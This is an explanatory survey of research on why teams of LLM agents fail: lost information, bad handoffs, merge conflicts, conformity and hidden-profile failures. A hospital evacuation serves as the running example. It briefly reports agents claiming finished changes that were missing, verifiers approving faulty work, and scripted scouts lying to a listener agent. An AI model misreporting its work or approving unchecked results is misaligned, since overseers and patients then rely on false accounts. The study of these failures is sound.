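H is the information the planner has when it decides, including the reports and any records it has opened. V(H) is the smallest expected loss that any planner could achieve with H. The rest of the planner's expected loss, e(H), comes from using H badly. Longer deliberation can reduce e(H), but only new information can reduce V(H).

Both kinds of error appear in the experiments in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026). The agents were copies of one model that held different private information, and the tasks were artificial and not safety-critical. In the simplest example, one agent is told which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another is told which type arrived. If the two types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match. Together, the reports contain no information about whether the connectors match,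 so even a perfect planner would be wrong half the time. V(H) is therefore 50% and e(H) is zero.

The full test also covered capacity and temperature. A formula that combined the agents' probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right, while a model that received the underlying specifications got all 60. The two Qwen models in this test reported exactly the right probabilities, so better estimates would not have closed the gap.

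In other tasks, reporting only probabilities can be sufficient. Suppose three independent sensors are each right 70% of the time, the prior probability of a fault is 50%, and all three sensors indicate a fault. The odds of a fault are then (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. A coordinator that averaged the three reported probabilities would get 70%. The reports contain everything the coordinator needs, so this error is part of e(H).

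Chu and Shen also found that the coordinator sometimes misused information even when it had every fact. It received a table of 1,024 yes-or-no values in a compact code and needed one entry. Qwen3.5-27B answered 22 of 25 cases correctly when it could use 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and all 25 when it could use 32,768. By contrast, no amount of extra reasoning would help a coordinator that received two reports of 50%.

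A coordinator can reduce the information lost by asking for what it needs before the specialist reports. With smaller tables and a 64-token limit on messages, the Qwen teams got 74 of 100 cases right when the agent with the table had to send entries without knowing which one mattered, and all 100 right when the other agent told it first. Asking first made no difference for tables that fitted into the message in compact code. The method also depends on the agents remembering to ask. A team of Gemma-4-E4B agents did not ask the question in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse with this method (35 correct) than without it (37).

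In the evacuation, the coordinator could have told the fleet specialist that four patients needed ventilators before asking for its report. That would have worked because the coordinator already knew of the need from the clinical specialist. It would not help with a constraint that only the fleet specialist could recognise.

### Reports and later reads

Ao and colleagues study a coordinator that can return to the records. Their model works as follows:

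1. Each specialist reads one source, such as the record for one appointment.
2. The specialist sends one message from a short, fixed list.
3. The coordinator looks at all the messages and may then open full records one at a time. Each read has a cost, and each result can change which record it opens next.
4. The coordinator stops when it has a complete plan or can prove that none exists. It may not guess, so its answer must be right in every situation that fits what it knows.

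One of their examples is a service centre with twelve appointments and room for eleven, so one appointment has to use another resource, such as an outside provider. Suppose each specialist knows whether any of six providers can take its appointment and, if so, which one, but can send only one of two messages. Under a naming rule, the specialist reports only whether provider A can take the appointment, while under a yes-or-no rule it reports only whether any provider can.

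Both reports are accurate and one bit long, but they leave the coordinator with different amounts of work. If a report names a provider, the coordinator can settle the plan at once. From a "yes", the coordinator learns only that a plan exists and must open one record to identify the provider. "Anything else" might mean provider B or nobody, so the coordinator may have to open many records in search of a provider.

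Ao and colleagues' formula gives the average number of records that the coordinator must open. The table applies it to twelve appointments, with two sets of probabilities that they use in their own calculations:

| What the twelve specialists report | A provider exists for 60% of appointments | A provider exists for 20% |
|---|---|---|
| All use the naming rule | 0.51 | 3.46 |
| All use the yes-or-no rule | 1.00 | 0.93 |
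| Best combination | 0.39 (ten name, two yes-or-no) | 0.93 (all yes-or-no) |

When providers are common, at least one of the twelve specialists can probably name one, so reports that name a provider work well. When providers are rare, the coordinator can finish immediately in 33% of cases with these reports, compared with 7% for yes-or-no reports, but it needs nearly four times as many reads overall. A developer who looked only at how often the coordinator finished immediately would therefore choose the wrong type of report when providers are rare.

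This penalty can grow without limit as the number of specialists rises. For example, a schedule might have 100 appointments, each with a 10% chance of having any provider and a 0.1% chance of having the one that the specialist may name. Naming then takes about nine reads on average, while yes-or-no reports take fewer than one. Even so, naming is again the rule that most often finishes immediately.

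### Why specialists may need to report different facts

A second example from Ao and colleagues concerns how reports fit together. Nine time slots, numbered 1 to 9, are arranged in a three-by-three grid, with slots 1, 2 and 3 in the top row. One specialist knows the only slot when a surgeon is free, and another knows the only slot when an operating theatre is free. The coordinator has to find out whether the two slots are the same. Each specialist can choose from three messages, and each later check is a yes-or-no question about one specialist's slot.

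In the identical design, both specialists report the row. If both report the top row, the coordinator might check whether the surgeon's slot is 1, then whether it is 2. If it is neither, it must be 3, and the coordinator needs a third check to see whether the theatre is free then. In the crossed design, one specialist reports the row and the other the column. A row and a column share only one slot, so the coordinator needs at most two checks, one for the surgeon and one for the theatre.

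More generally, with r messages and s slots in each cell of the grid, identical reports can need r × s checks, and crossed reports can need s + 1. For r = 3 and s = 1, that is three checks for identical reports and two for crossed reports.

In both designs, each report narrows nine slots to three, so a measure that scores one report at a time can't tell the two designs apart. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) uses such a measure, scoring a summarising model by the mutual information between a text and its summary. It finds that this score strongly predicts how well a second model can use the summary. One summariser with 7 billion weights conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token as a version with 1.5 billion. The score is a sensible way to choose a summariser, but a hospital would also have to test whether its specialists' reports work in combination.

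Crossed reports need at most two checks and identical reports at most three, but crossed reports do not always need fewer. If the surgeon's and the theatre's slots are independent and random, identical reports name different rows two thirds of the time, so the coordinator can rule out a match without any checks. With the questions above, identical reports need about 0.9 checks on average and crossed reports about 1.3. The crossed design might still suit a coordinator with a strict deadline, because its maximum is lower.

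Ao and colleagues find a similar conflict when the coordinator doesn't know in advance what it will need. Suppose each of three ambulances may or may not have a working ventilator, and a spare is in one of eight storerooms. A specialist that can send only one of eight possible messages can either report the status of all three ambulances or name the storeroom. Assume 80% of later questions are about the ambulances, split equally among them, and 20% are about the spare.

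If the coordinator had to answer without checking, it would be wrong 17.5% of the time with the ambulance report and 40% of the time with the storeroom report. But with the ambulance report, it may have to check seven storerooms to find the spare, while with the storeroom report, a single check answers any question about an ambulance. The average number of checks is similar, at 0.88 and 0.80, so the choice depends on how dangerous a rare long search would be.

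### Two report forms are enough

The naming and yes-or-no rules are special cases of a more general result. Ao and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of allocation problems, each specialist needs only one of two report forms, however many different messages it can send. In the first form, all but one of the messages name the most likely resources, and the last covers everything else, including "none". In the second, one message means "none", one means "something is available but unnamed", and any others name the most likely resources. They also evaluated 207,632 report designs on small problems and found none better than these two forms.

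A developer could therefore ignore the huge number of other ways to summarise a record and only decide which specialists use which form. That is a real simplification, but it depends on several assumptions:

- Reports are accurate, and a later read reveals the true record.
- The sources don't change between the report and the read.
- What one source contains gives no information about the others.
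- An extra available resource never makes a workable plan impossible.
- A resource's contribution depends on which source it comes from, and its identity makes no further difference.

An evacuation could violate most of these assumptions. Ventilators fail, several ambulances may depend on the same oxygen supply, and a vehicle with a ventilator is more useful than one without. The theorem is a good starting point for designing a hospital's form, but it can't guarantee that the form is complete.

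The savings can also be small compared with the total effort. In one calculation with 24 tasks, some records took ten times as much effort to read as others. Later reads took 5.8 units of effort in a design that minimised effort, compared with 11.6 in a design that minimised the number of reads. But the specialists had already used 132 units to read every record once, so the total fell by only about 4%.

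### Experiments with language agents

Ao and colleagues then tested the designs on agents, which they describe only as a language model-based coding assistant. The agents had different private information and received no search procedure or corrections. They worked on service assignments like the one with twelve appointments, which involve planning but are not safety-critical.

The first test had 24 cases with four, six or eight sources and two possible messages per specialist. A complete plan existed in 21 of them. The combination of report forms that the theory recommends required fewer reads on average than either form alone. The 95% interval for the average number of reads saved per case was 0.21 to 0.75 compared with naming alone, and 0.08 to 1.08 compared with yes-or-no reports alone. The direction agrees with the theory, but each setting had only four cases, and the second interval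 includes savings close to zero.

Another 12 cases had unequal workloads and reading costs. Reading every record once cost 26.5 units on average, so the initial inspection was again a large expense.

The experiment most relevant to the split between V(H) and e(H) used eight of the original 24 cases to compare decisions made from the reports alone with decisions by reviewers that could open the full records. Access to the records improved decisions even though the agents had already used their reports as well as possible. The remaining errors therefore came from V(H), and further discussion of the same reports could not have removed them. Eight cases can illustrate this problem but are far too few to estimate how often it would matter in a hospital.

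### What changed from the first version

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, proved a broader result: a central decision-maker with the same information can always do at least as well as a network of agents. The reason is essentially the one Tran and Kiela give. The result also covers specialists with private records, provided the central decision-maker can see all of those records.

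Its experiments were much less like planning. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini with different instructions passed messages down a chain to answer 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. One agent got 90.7% right. Accuracy was 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, the last of which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

A normal team would lose less than these figures indicate. Only the first agent saw the question, and it was told to analyse it without answering, so later agents had to reconstruct the problem from that analysis. On 50 of the questions, a three-agent chain that passed on a probability for each option scored 75.2%, compared with 58.1% for one that passed on prose. But the first agent in the probability version was allowed to estimate the answer, so part of the gain may not come from the format.

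The revised paper keeps V(H) as the benchmark for what any planner could do with the information it holds. Its practical question is now what specialists should report and which records the coordinator should open afterwards, rather than whether to delegate. This is more useful for a hospital where no single model is allowed to see everything, since the hospital couldn't build a planner with full access even if that planner were proven to do better.

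The March version also included a rule for human review that fits the same framework. Under this rule, a planner should hand a decision to a person when the lowest risk it can achieve with its information is higher than the expected loss from review. The rule doesn't depend on the number of agents or the length of their discussion.

### The report that would have saved the evacuation plan

In the hospital example, the fleet specialist should have reported "four ambulances, of which units 1 and 3 have a ventilator". From the number of ambulances with ventilators, the coordinator could have worked out that each wave could take at most two ventilated patients. The unit names are also necessary for putting those patients in the right vehicles. A yes or no for each ambulance, four bits in total, is enough to convey both the number and the units.

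The error had both components of Ao and colleagues' split. No planner could have known from the report "four ambulances are available" whether four ventilated patients could leave together. But the coordinator also assumed the ambulances had ventilators, though the report didn't mention any. A better planner would have noticed the omission and checked the fleet records.

Reading the ambulance records would have taken little time. The coordinator's plan needed a ventilator in all four ambulances, so one vehicle without a ventilator was enough to rule out the plan. If the coordinator opened the records in random order, it would find such a vehicle after 1.7 reads on average and three at most. Finding both equipped ambulances would take 3.3 reads on average and four at most. If each read were a two-minute radio call, the worst case would take eight minutes.

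Eight minutes is still too long to hold the ambulances, because their 12 trips fill all three hours. The coordinator could avoid the delay by sending four of the other patients first and making the calls while the ambulances were out. Two ventilated patients could then travel in each of the remaining waves. That plan is valid, although it moves the most fragile patients later than the best plan would.

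A later read also would not catch a ventilator that breaks after the call, so somebody would have to check again before each departure. The coordinator would still have to pass the restriction on to the dispatcher intact. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) reports that shortened handoffs can drop a fixed restriction or turn an order to stop into a caveat. If that happened here, the ventilated patients could end up in the wrong ambulances even though the coordinator's plan was correct.

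## How do dividing the work and passing it on cause failures?

The evacuation plan failed because a report left something out, but a team can also fail before its members write their reports or after the coordinator has read them. The coordinator may split the work badly, leave a part unassigned, or describe a part ambiguously. Later, an assumption can get lost in a handoff, finished parts can conflict, or the team can stop too early. Most of the evidence comes from teams that write software, because researchers can test the combined code.

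### The most common failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled the best-known catalogue of these failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied 150 traces (full logs of what the agents wrote and did) and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. They then used these types to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building agent teams. The agents were general models that differed mainly in their instructions and tools, and the tasks, such as programming and mathematics, were not safety-critical.

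| Group | Types of failure, with their share of all failures found |
|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating a finished step (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), leaving the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
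| Checking the work (24%) | Approving wrong work (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The human experts agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), but that figure comes from only 15 traces. OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of the 1,642 traces.

The shares don't show how many failures a single agent would have avoided. More than half of the labels belong to four types that a single agent can also produce: repeating steps, not recognising when to stop, disobeying task instructions and acting against its own reasoning. Withholding information, ignoring input and not asking for clarification together make up less than 10%. This may be an undercount, since a fact an agent never mentions is hard to spot in a log.

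The mix of failures would also differ in a team whose members have private records, like the hospital's fleet specialist. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations, as the catalogue defines them, require a shared process, so they don't arise when each agent holds its own context. These three types make up about 21% of the labels that Cemri and colleagues assigned.

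### Splitting and assigning the work

A split is wrong if it separates facts that the plan has to combine. Dividing the evacuation into patients and vehicles does this, because the ventilator rule connects the two. The coordinator could instead give each specialist one of the three waves, with access to all patient and vehicle records. Each wave would then probably respect the ventilator limit, but two specialists might put the same patient in different waves, or each might leave a difficult patient to the other. The coordinator would therefore need to check that every patient is in exactly one wave.

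A task assigned to no specialist is easy to miss because every specialist can still finish its own job. Suppose one specialist assigns patients to ambulances and another finds free beds at other hospitals. If neither has to check that a ventilated patient's bed has a ventilator, both can report success while the patient travels to a ward that can't treat them.

Writing clearer instructions does not always fix an ambiguous assignment, as one example from Cemri and colleagues shows. The researchers asked ChatDev, a framework whose agents play roles in a software company, to write a standard version of the word game Wordle with a new five-letter word each day. Its program used a small, fixed list of words. When they explicitly asked for a game without a fixed list, ChatDev used one anyway and introduced new errors. The original request may have been ambiguous, but the agents also failed to carry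 a clear requirement through to the finished program.

### Handoffs and the Mars Climate Orbiter

In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter after a bad handoff between two human teams. Spacecraft engineers at the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, supplied data on small thruster firings to navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who used it to calculate the orbiter's path. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the ground software gave the thruster data in pound-seconds, but the navigation software treated the numbers as newton-seconds. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so a firing of 10 pound-seconds would count as 10 newton-seconds instead of 44.5.

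The errors added up over a nine-month journey. The navigators had planned a closest approach of 226 km above Mars, and the orbiter needed to stay at least 80 km up to survive. NASA later estimated that it came within 57 km.

The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the ground software didn't follow it, and the navigators assumed that it did. The investigators found no sign that anyone had tested this software from end to end.

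The teams also had several chances to catch the mistake:

- In April 1999, within about a week of starting to use the files, the navigators saw that the data understated the effect of the thrusters. They tried to resolve this by email instead of using the formal procedure for reporting problems.
- The spacecraft calculated the same quantity correctly and sent it to Earth. The navigators didn't know this until long after launch, so they missed an early comparison that might have exposed the error.
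- Shortly before arrival, the teams discussed an extra manoeuvre that could have raised the orbiter to a safer altitude. Nobody had completed the analysis, tests or procedures for it.

Nobody was responsible for the Mars Climate Orbiter's extra manoeuvre. The investigation board recommended that NASA's next Mars mission appoint someone to lead preparations for its own extra manoeuvre. In an announcement reprinted in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, NASA blamed the failure to detect the error more than the error itself.

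For the hospital, adding a ventilator field to the report form is therefore not enough. A program should also reject a blank or impossible entry, and somebody should compare the entry with a second source, such as the ambulance crew.

Teams of language models also accept reports without checking them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents forecasting an event. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the chain produced a confident probability.

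In another case, from Cemri and colleagues, one agent had information that a login name had to be a phone number but didn't pass it to the supervising agent. The supervisor didn't ask for clarification, and the team gave up after repeated failed logins that one message from either agent could have prevented.

### Do the finished parts fit together?

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two agents can make compatible changes to the same software. Each of its 652 tasks asks for two new features that affect overlapping or related code. In the team version, each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time. When they finish, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the solo version, one agent builds both features.

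Both agents ran on the same model, so the team had no extra expertise. The agents differed only in their assignments and in the information available to them.

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
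| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

A smaller computation budget is unlikely to explain the drop, since each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair could take up to 200. Some of the loss may come from working on separate copies, which a pair has to merge and a single agent does not. Two hospital planners editing one shared schedule would see each other's changes and might do better.

Messaging did not help overall. GPT-5 pairs succeeded in about 28% of tasks with or without it, although messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. The agents did use messages to avoid editing the same lines. When the first message contained a plan, 29% of runs had a merge conflict, compared with 52% of other runs. But code that merges without a conflict can still combine incompatible decisions.

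One task involved a function that groups items, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different, and the other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The second agent said the first option was on by default, though it should have been off, and neither agent noticed the discrepancy. Hospital planners could make a similar mistake if they agreed on who fills in which rows of a timetable but not on whether "09:00" means departure or arrival.

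Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly stated its plan, but the other didn't take it into account. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, for example by reporting that it had finished a change that was missing from the merged code. The other 26% were communication breakdowns, such as a direct question that went unanswered.

Some successful pairs agreed on exact boundaries that both agents confirmed, but this was rare. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents make promises their partners can check, for example by pasting the changed code into the message. In an evacuation, the fleet specialist could send the vehicle assignments instead of writing "vehicles arranged".

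A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, also did worse in an ordinary pair than alone. On 47 of the tasks in *Relic* (2026), a single agent solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair organised by the paper's own method solved 28. The lead of two tasks over one agent is too small to show that the team is better, but the result suggests that good organisation can recover most of the loss. This result comes from the same paper that proposed the method.

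#### Parts that pass alone and fail together

Other researchers have tried to isolate the failures that appear only when separate pieces of work are combined. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a shop's price database. One agent speeds up the shop by storing copies of prices, and makes the existing update function delete outdated copies. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, but this function changes only the database. Both changes work alone, but after they are merged, the shop can lower a price from 100 to 80 and still show customers 100.

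To count such failures, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each change alone and on both together. If F_A and F_B are the tests that fail with each change alone, and F_AB are those that fail with both, the interference is

Δ = the number of tests in F_AB that are in neither F_A nor F_B.

Suppose change A fails test 1, change B passes every test, and the combination fails tests 1, 4 and 7. Then Δ is 2, because only the failures on tests 4 and 7 are new. Both changes and the combination must be run on the same tests. Xia and colleagues first tested each change only on its own task, so old faults looked new when they tested the combination.

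How often interference occurs depends on the tasks. On 36 tasks designed so that one change would break something the other relied on, GPT-5.5 produced interference in 105 of 108 runs. But in 834 runs on pairs of real changes to Django, a widely used web framework, interference occurred only once. People had already reviewed the original versions of those changes and may have removed such conflicts. The rate for unreviewed work is probably between the two, but these tests can't show where.

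A message describing the other change fixed 89 of the 108 runs on the designed tasks. This result shows what ideal communication could achieve, because the message was complete and accurate and described finished work. Agents working at the same time would often have to describe unfinished changes.

A hospital could use the same method to check the clinical part, the fleet part and the joint plan against one list of constraints, including those that link patients to vehicles. The ventilator error would show up only in the joint plan.

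### Stopping too early

A team also needs to know when its work is finished. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program that passed ChatDev's checks, such as whether the code compiled, but had faults when it ran because nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. A hospital team could make the same mistake by checking that every patient has an ambulance without checking the equipment.

Cemri and colleagues tried two remedies for ChatDev. The first rewrote the agents' instructions, partly so that only senior roles could end a discussion. The second changed the structure so that work went back for revision until the "chief technology officer" agent confirmed that it met every review comment, or until the team reached a limit on rounds. On 32 small programming projects, the number of successes rose from 8 (25.0%) to 11 (34.4%) with the new instructions and to 13 (40.6%) with the new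 structure.

With another framework, AG2, better instructions raised GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics from about 85% to 90%, while a new structure made little difference. Both remedies can help, but even the best version of ChatDev failed most of its projects. The extra rounds may also have used more computation, so better organisation may not explain the whole gain.

These models are now old. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same labels to three newer ones and finds that wrong verification, where an agent approves a faulty result, is still much more common in failed runs:

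| Model | Failed runs with wrong verification | Successful runs with wrong verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The agents were investigating problems rather than planning, so this is only a partial replication, but it suggests the problem persists in newer models. The successful runs also show that a mistaken approval doesn't always ruin the result.

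### Which agent caused the failure?

If a plan injures someone, investigators will want to know which agent was responsible. Finding this out from the logs is called failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step to look for as the earliest one whose error makes the team fail. Agent accuracy is how often a method names the right agent, and step accuracy is how often it finds the exact step.

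Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step that caused it. If three agents each wrote 20 steps of a 60-step log, a random guess would be right a third of the time for the agent and one time in 60 for the step.

Researchers often test failure-attribution methods on Who&When, a collection of failed runs with the decisive mistakes marked. Every method compared in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) was much less accurate at identifying the step where the mistake occurred than at identifying the agent that made it. Zhu (2026), in *StepFinder*, attributes part of the difficulty to long logs full of repetition and irrelevant detail.

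These collections can also be small and dated. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses one with 184 failed runs, all by GPT-4o agents. *BLADE* (2026) reports tests on a newer set, Who&When Pro. The tests use five subsets of data and cover three team designs, including a debating team and a fixed pipeline. Some of the failures arose naturally, and researchers planted others. The methods are not given the correct answer, which is realistic because a hospital may not know what the best plan would have been.

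Having another model investigate a failure doesn't settle what caused it. Tests with the *Maestro* suite (separate from the coordinator of the same name) showed that model judges could disagree about the cause even when they had identical inputs. This weakens the argument that a team's reports make its failures easy to investigate.

Even with a perfect log, people can disagree about what counts as the earliest error. In the evacuation, it could be the fleet specialist's true but incomplete report or the coordinator's assumption about the ambulances. It could also be the design of the report form, but its developer doesn't appear in the log.

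NASA used a similar definition for the orbiter. It defined the "root cause" as the first action or omission in the chain of events that somebody could have controlled, and the board concluded that this was the use of the wrong unit of measurement. But the board also listed eight contributing causes, including poor communication, training and testing. A hospital that looked only for a single agent at fault would miss causes like these.

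### How small losses add up

Suppose the fact that a patient needs a ventilator passes from the ward record to the clinical specialist, the coordinator, the dispatcher, the ambulance crew and finally the receiving hospital. That is five handoffs. If each preserves the fact 97% of the time and the losses are independent, the chance that it survives them all is

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86.

The fact would be missing in about one case in seven. Each handoff would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time for the fact to get through in 99% of cases.

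This calculation is too pessimistic if people or programs catch mistakes. If the next recipient repairs 80% of the losses, the fact is lost in only 0.6% of handoffs, and the chance of success rises to 0.994⁵, or about 97%. Some losses also do no harm, for instance if the patient would have travelled in an ambulance with a ventilator anyway. Both effects may help explain why teams in the budget comparisons failed only slightly more often than single agents.

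The calculation can also be too optimistic. In a small test on 46 tasks, Khatua and colleagues found that success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent had one part to complete and the parts succeeded independently, the two-agent result would imply a success rate of about 83% per part. Three agents should then have succeeded 57% of the time and four 47%. The larger teams did worse than that, possibly because each new agent can clash with all the others.

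Losses may also be correlated. If all five handoffs use the same model to write summaries, they may all drop the same kind of fact. In the extreme case, every handoff fails on the same 3% of patients. The overall success rate is then 97% instead of 86%, but those patients would lose the vital fact every time. Sending the report through another copy of the same model would probably not help them.

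## Why do agents agree on a bad plan or obstruct each other?

A team can make a bad plan even if no message gets lost. Suppose the hospital's specialists discuss the first wave of ambulances as equals. The clinical, route and bed specialists have all read that four ambulances are available, so they propose sending all four ventilated patients at once. Only the fleet specialist has read that two of the ambulances have no ventilator, and it may agree with the other three anyway or never mention the problem. The specialists may also have conflicting goals, and then sharing every fact won't be enough.

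### Deference to a majority

In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often abandon a correct judgement when everyone else in a group contradicts it. His participants went along with a unanimous but wrong group in about 32% of trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion weights. Each model answered a question alone, then answered it again after reading what other models had supposedly said. The table shows how often a model replaced its own correct answer with the wrong one it had read.

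| What the other models said | General knowledge (MMLU) | Advanced science (GPQA) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most gave a wrong answer, one gave the right one | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The same, stated with certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |

Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. But even when models had kept a correct answer against one wrong peer, they changed it against four wrong peers 14.7% of the time on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

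A model's size didn't predict how often it deferred. Models deferred most on subjects they knew poorly, which is partly sensible, and on facts they couldn't work out for themselves, such as numbers and dates. The number of ventilators in a fleet is such a fact, but the fleet specialist can read it in the records and might defend it better than an answer recalled from memory.

Models told to stand firm also reject correct advice. With the strongest published method, models kept 7.9 points more of their correct MMLU answers but adopted 15.3 points fewer of the correct answers that peers offered. Asking models to reason before answering improved both measures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only on subjects where they could reliably derive the answer.

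These peers were scripted, and none of the questions involved planning. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) finds that in live discussions, language models move towards their peers' answers more strongly than people do. A single switch to a worse majority answer could cancel the benefit of the discussion.

### Facts that only one agent holds

Psychologists have studied the fleet specialist's position since 1985 with hidden-profile tests. In these tests, the facts that everyone in the group knows favour a wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when members combine the facts each holds privately. A 2012 meta-analysis of human studies, described in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups talked much more about shared facts than private ones.

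*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents 65 such tests for language models. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that West City and East Town have good shelter, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is almost as high as the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Each of these four facts is easy to dismiss alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the group should take the road to North Hill.

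Across 15 models, groups made up of copies of the same model, each with different private information, chose correctly 30.1% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. People had the same difficulty, but less severely. On three of the tests, human groups scored 38.5% after discussion, while people with all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% and 73.3% under the same two conditions.

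The agents could combine the facts but often failed to mention them. On 18 of the tests, Li and colleagues made each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. Agents can easily do this when each has a few sentences of information, but a fleet specialist can't disclose hundreds of pages of records this way.

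Another method is more practical because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which fact is missing. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. This raised the two models' scores to 80.0% and 72.7%.

Telling one agent to argue against the others was much less reliable. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%, apparently because Gemini's groups already coordinated well.

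Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a hidden-profile test of newer models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, with 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other Claude models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, because the shared facts misled them. A better model can therefore avoid most of these failures, but the Mythos 5 groups still scored about 15 points lower than a single agent with all the facts, which came close to 100%.

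A coordinator might help by drawing out private facts before it asks for a decision. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with people instead of AI agents. In 138 groups of three, a language model acting as facilitator raised the rate of correct agreement on a hiring task from 32.6% to 56.5%.

### When the lone voice is wrong

A team that always believes its lone dissenter will sometimes follow a bad report. Anthropic tested this risk with a listener agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally did better.

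Telling agents to trust lone reports would help in the hidden-profile test but hurt in this one. Anthropic notes that human institutions handle the problem with tools such as reputation and peer review, which agents mostly lack. The hospital can settle a dispute about ventilators more simply, because the coordinator can check the fleet records.

### Does a team do as well as its best member?

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of four models with the best model in each team. The models discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. None had a fixed role or authority over the others, so the results may not apply to a team with a coordinator.

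In one task, Pappu and colleagues had four agents running on small, older models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini) rank 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the Moon. Only one agent, the expert, received NASA's assessment of the items. The researchers measured error by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position. The expert's error was about 15 when it worked alone. The team's error was 25.1 when nobody knew who the expert was, and 25.4 when the researchers named the expert and told the others to start from its ranking. When all four agents had NASA's assessment, the team's error was 16.2, so discussion alone did little harm.

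The researchers also gave teams of stronger, more varied models 100 questions from each of five tests:

| Test | Best member alone | Team | Team told who is best on each question | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
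| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The paper's headline claim is that teams lose up to 41.1% compared with their expert. The baseline for this claim is the last column, which assumes a perfect selector. Compared with the best single member, the teams did about equally well on four tests and clearly worse only in mathematics.

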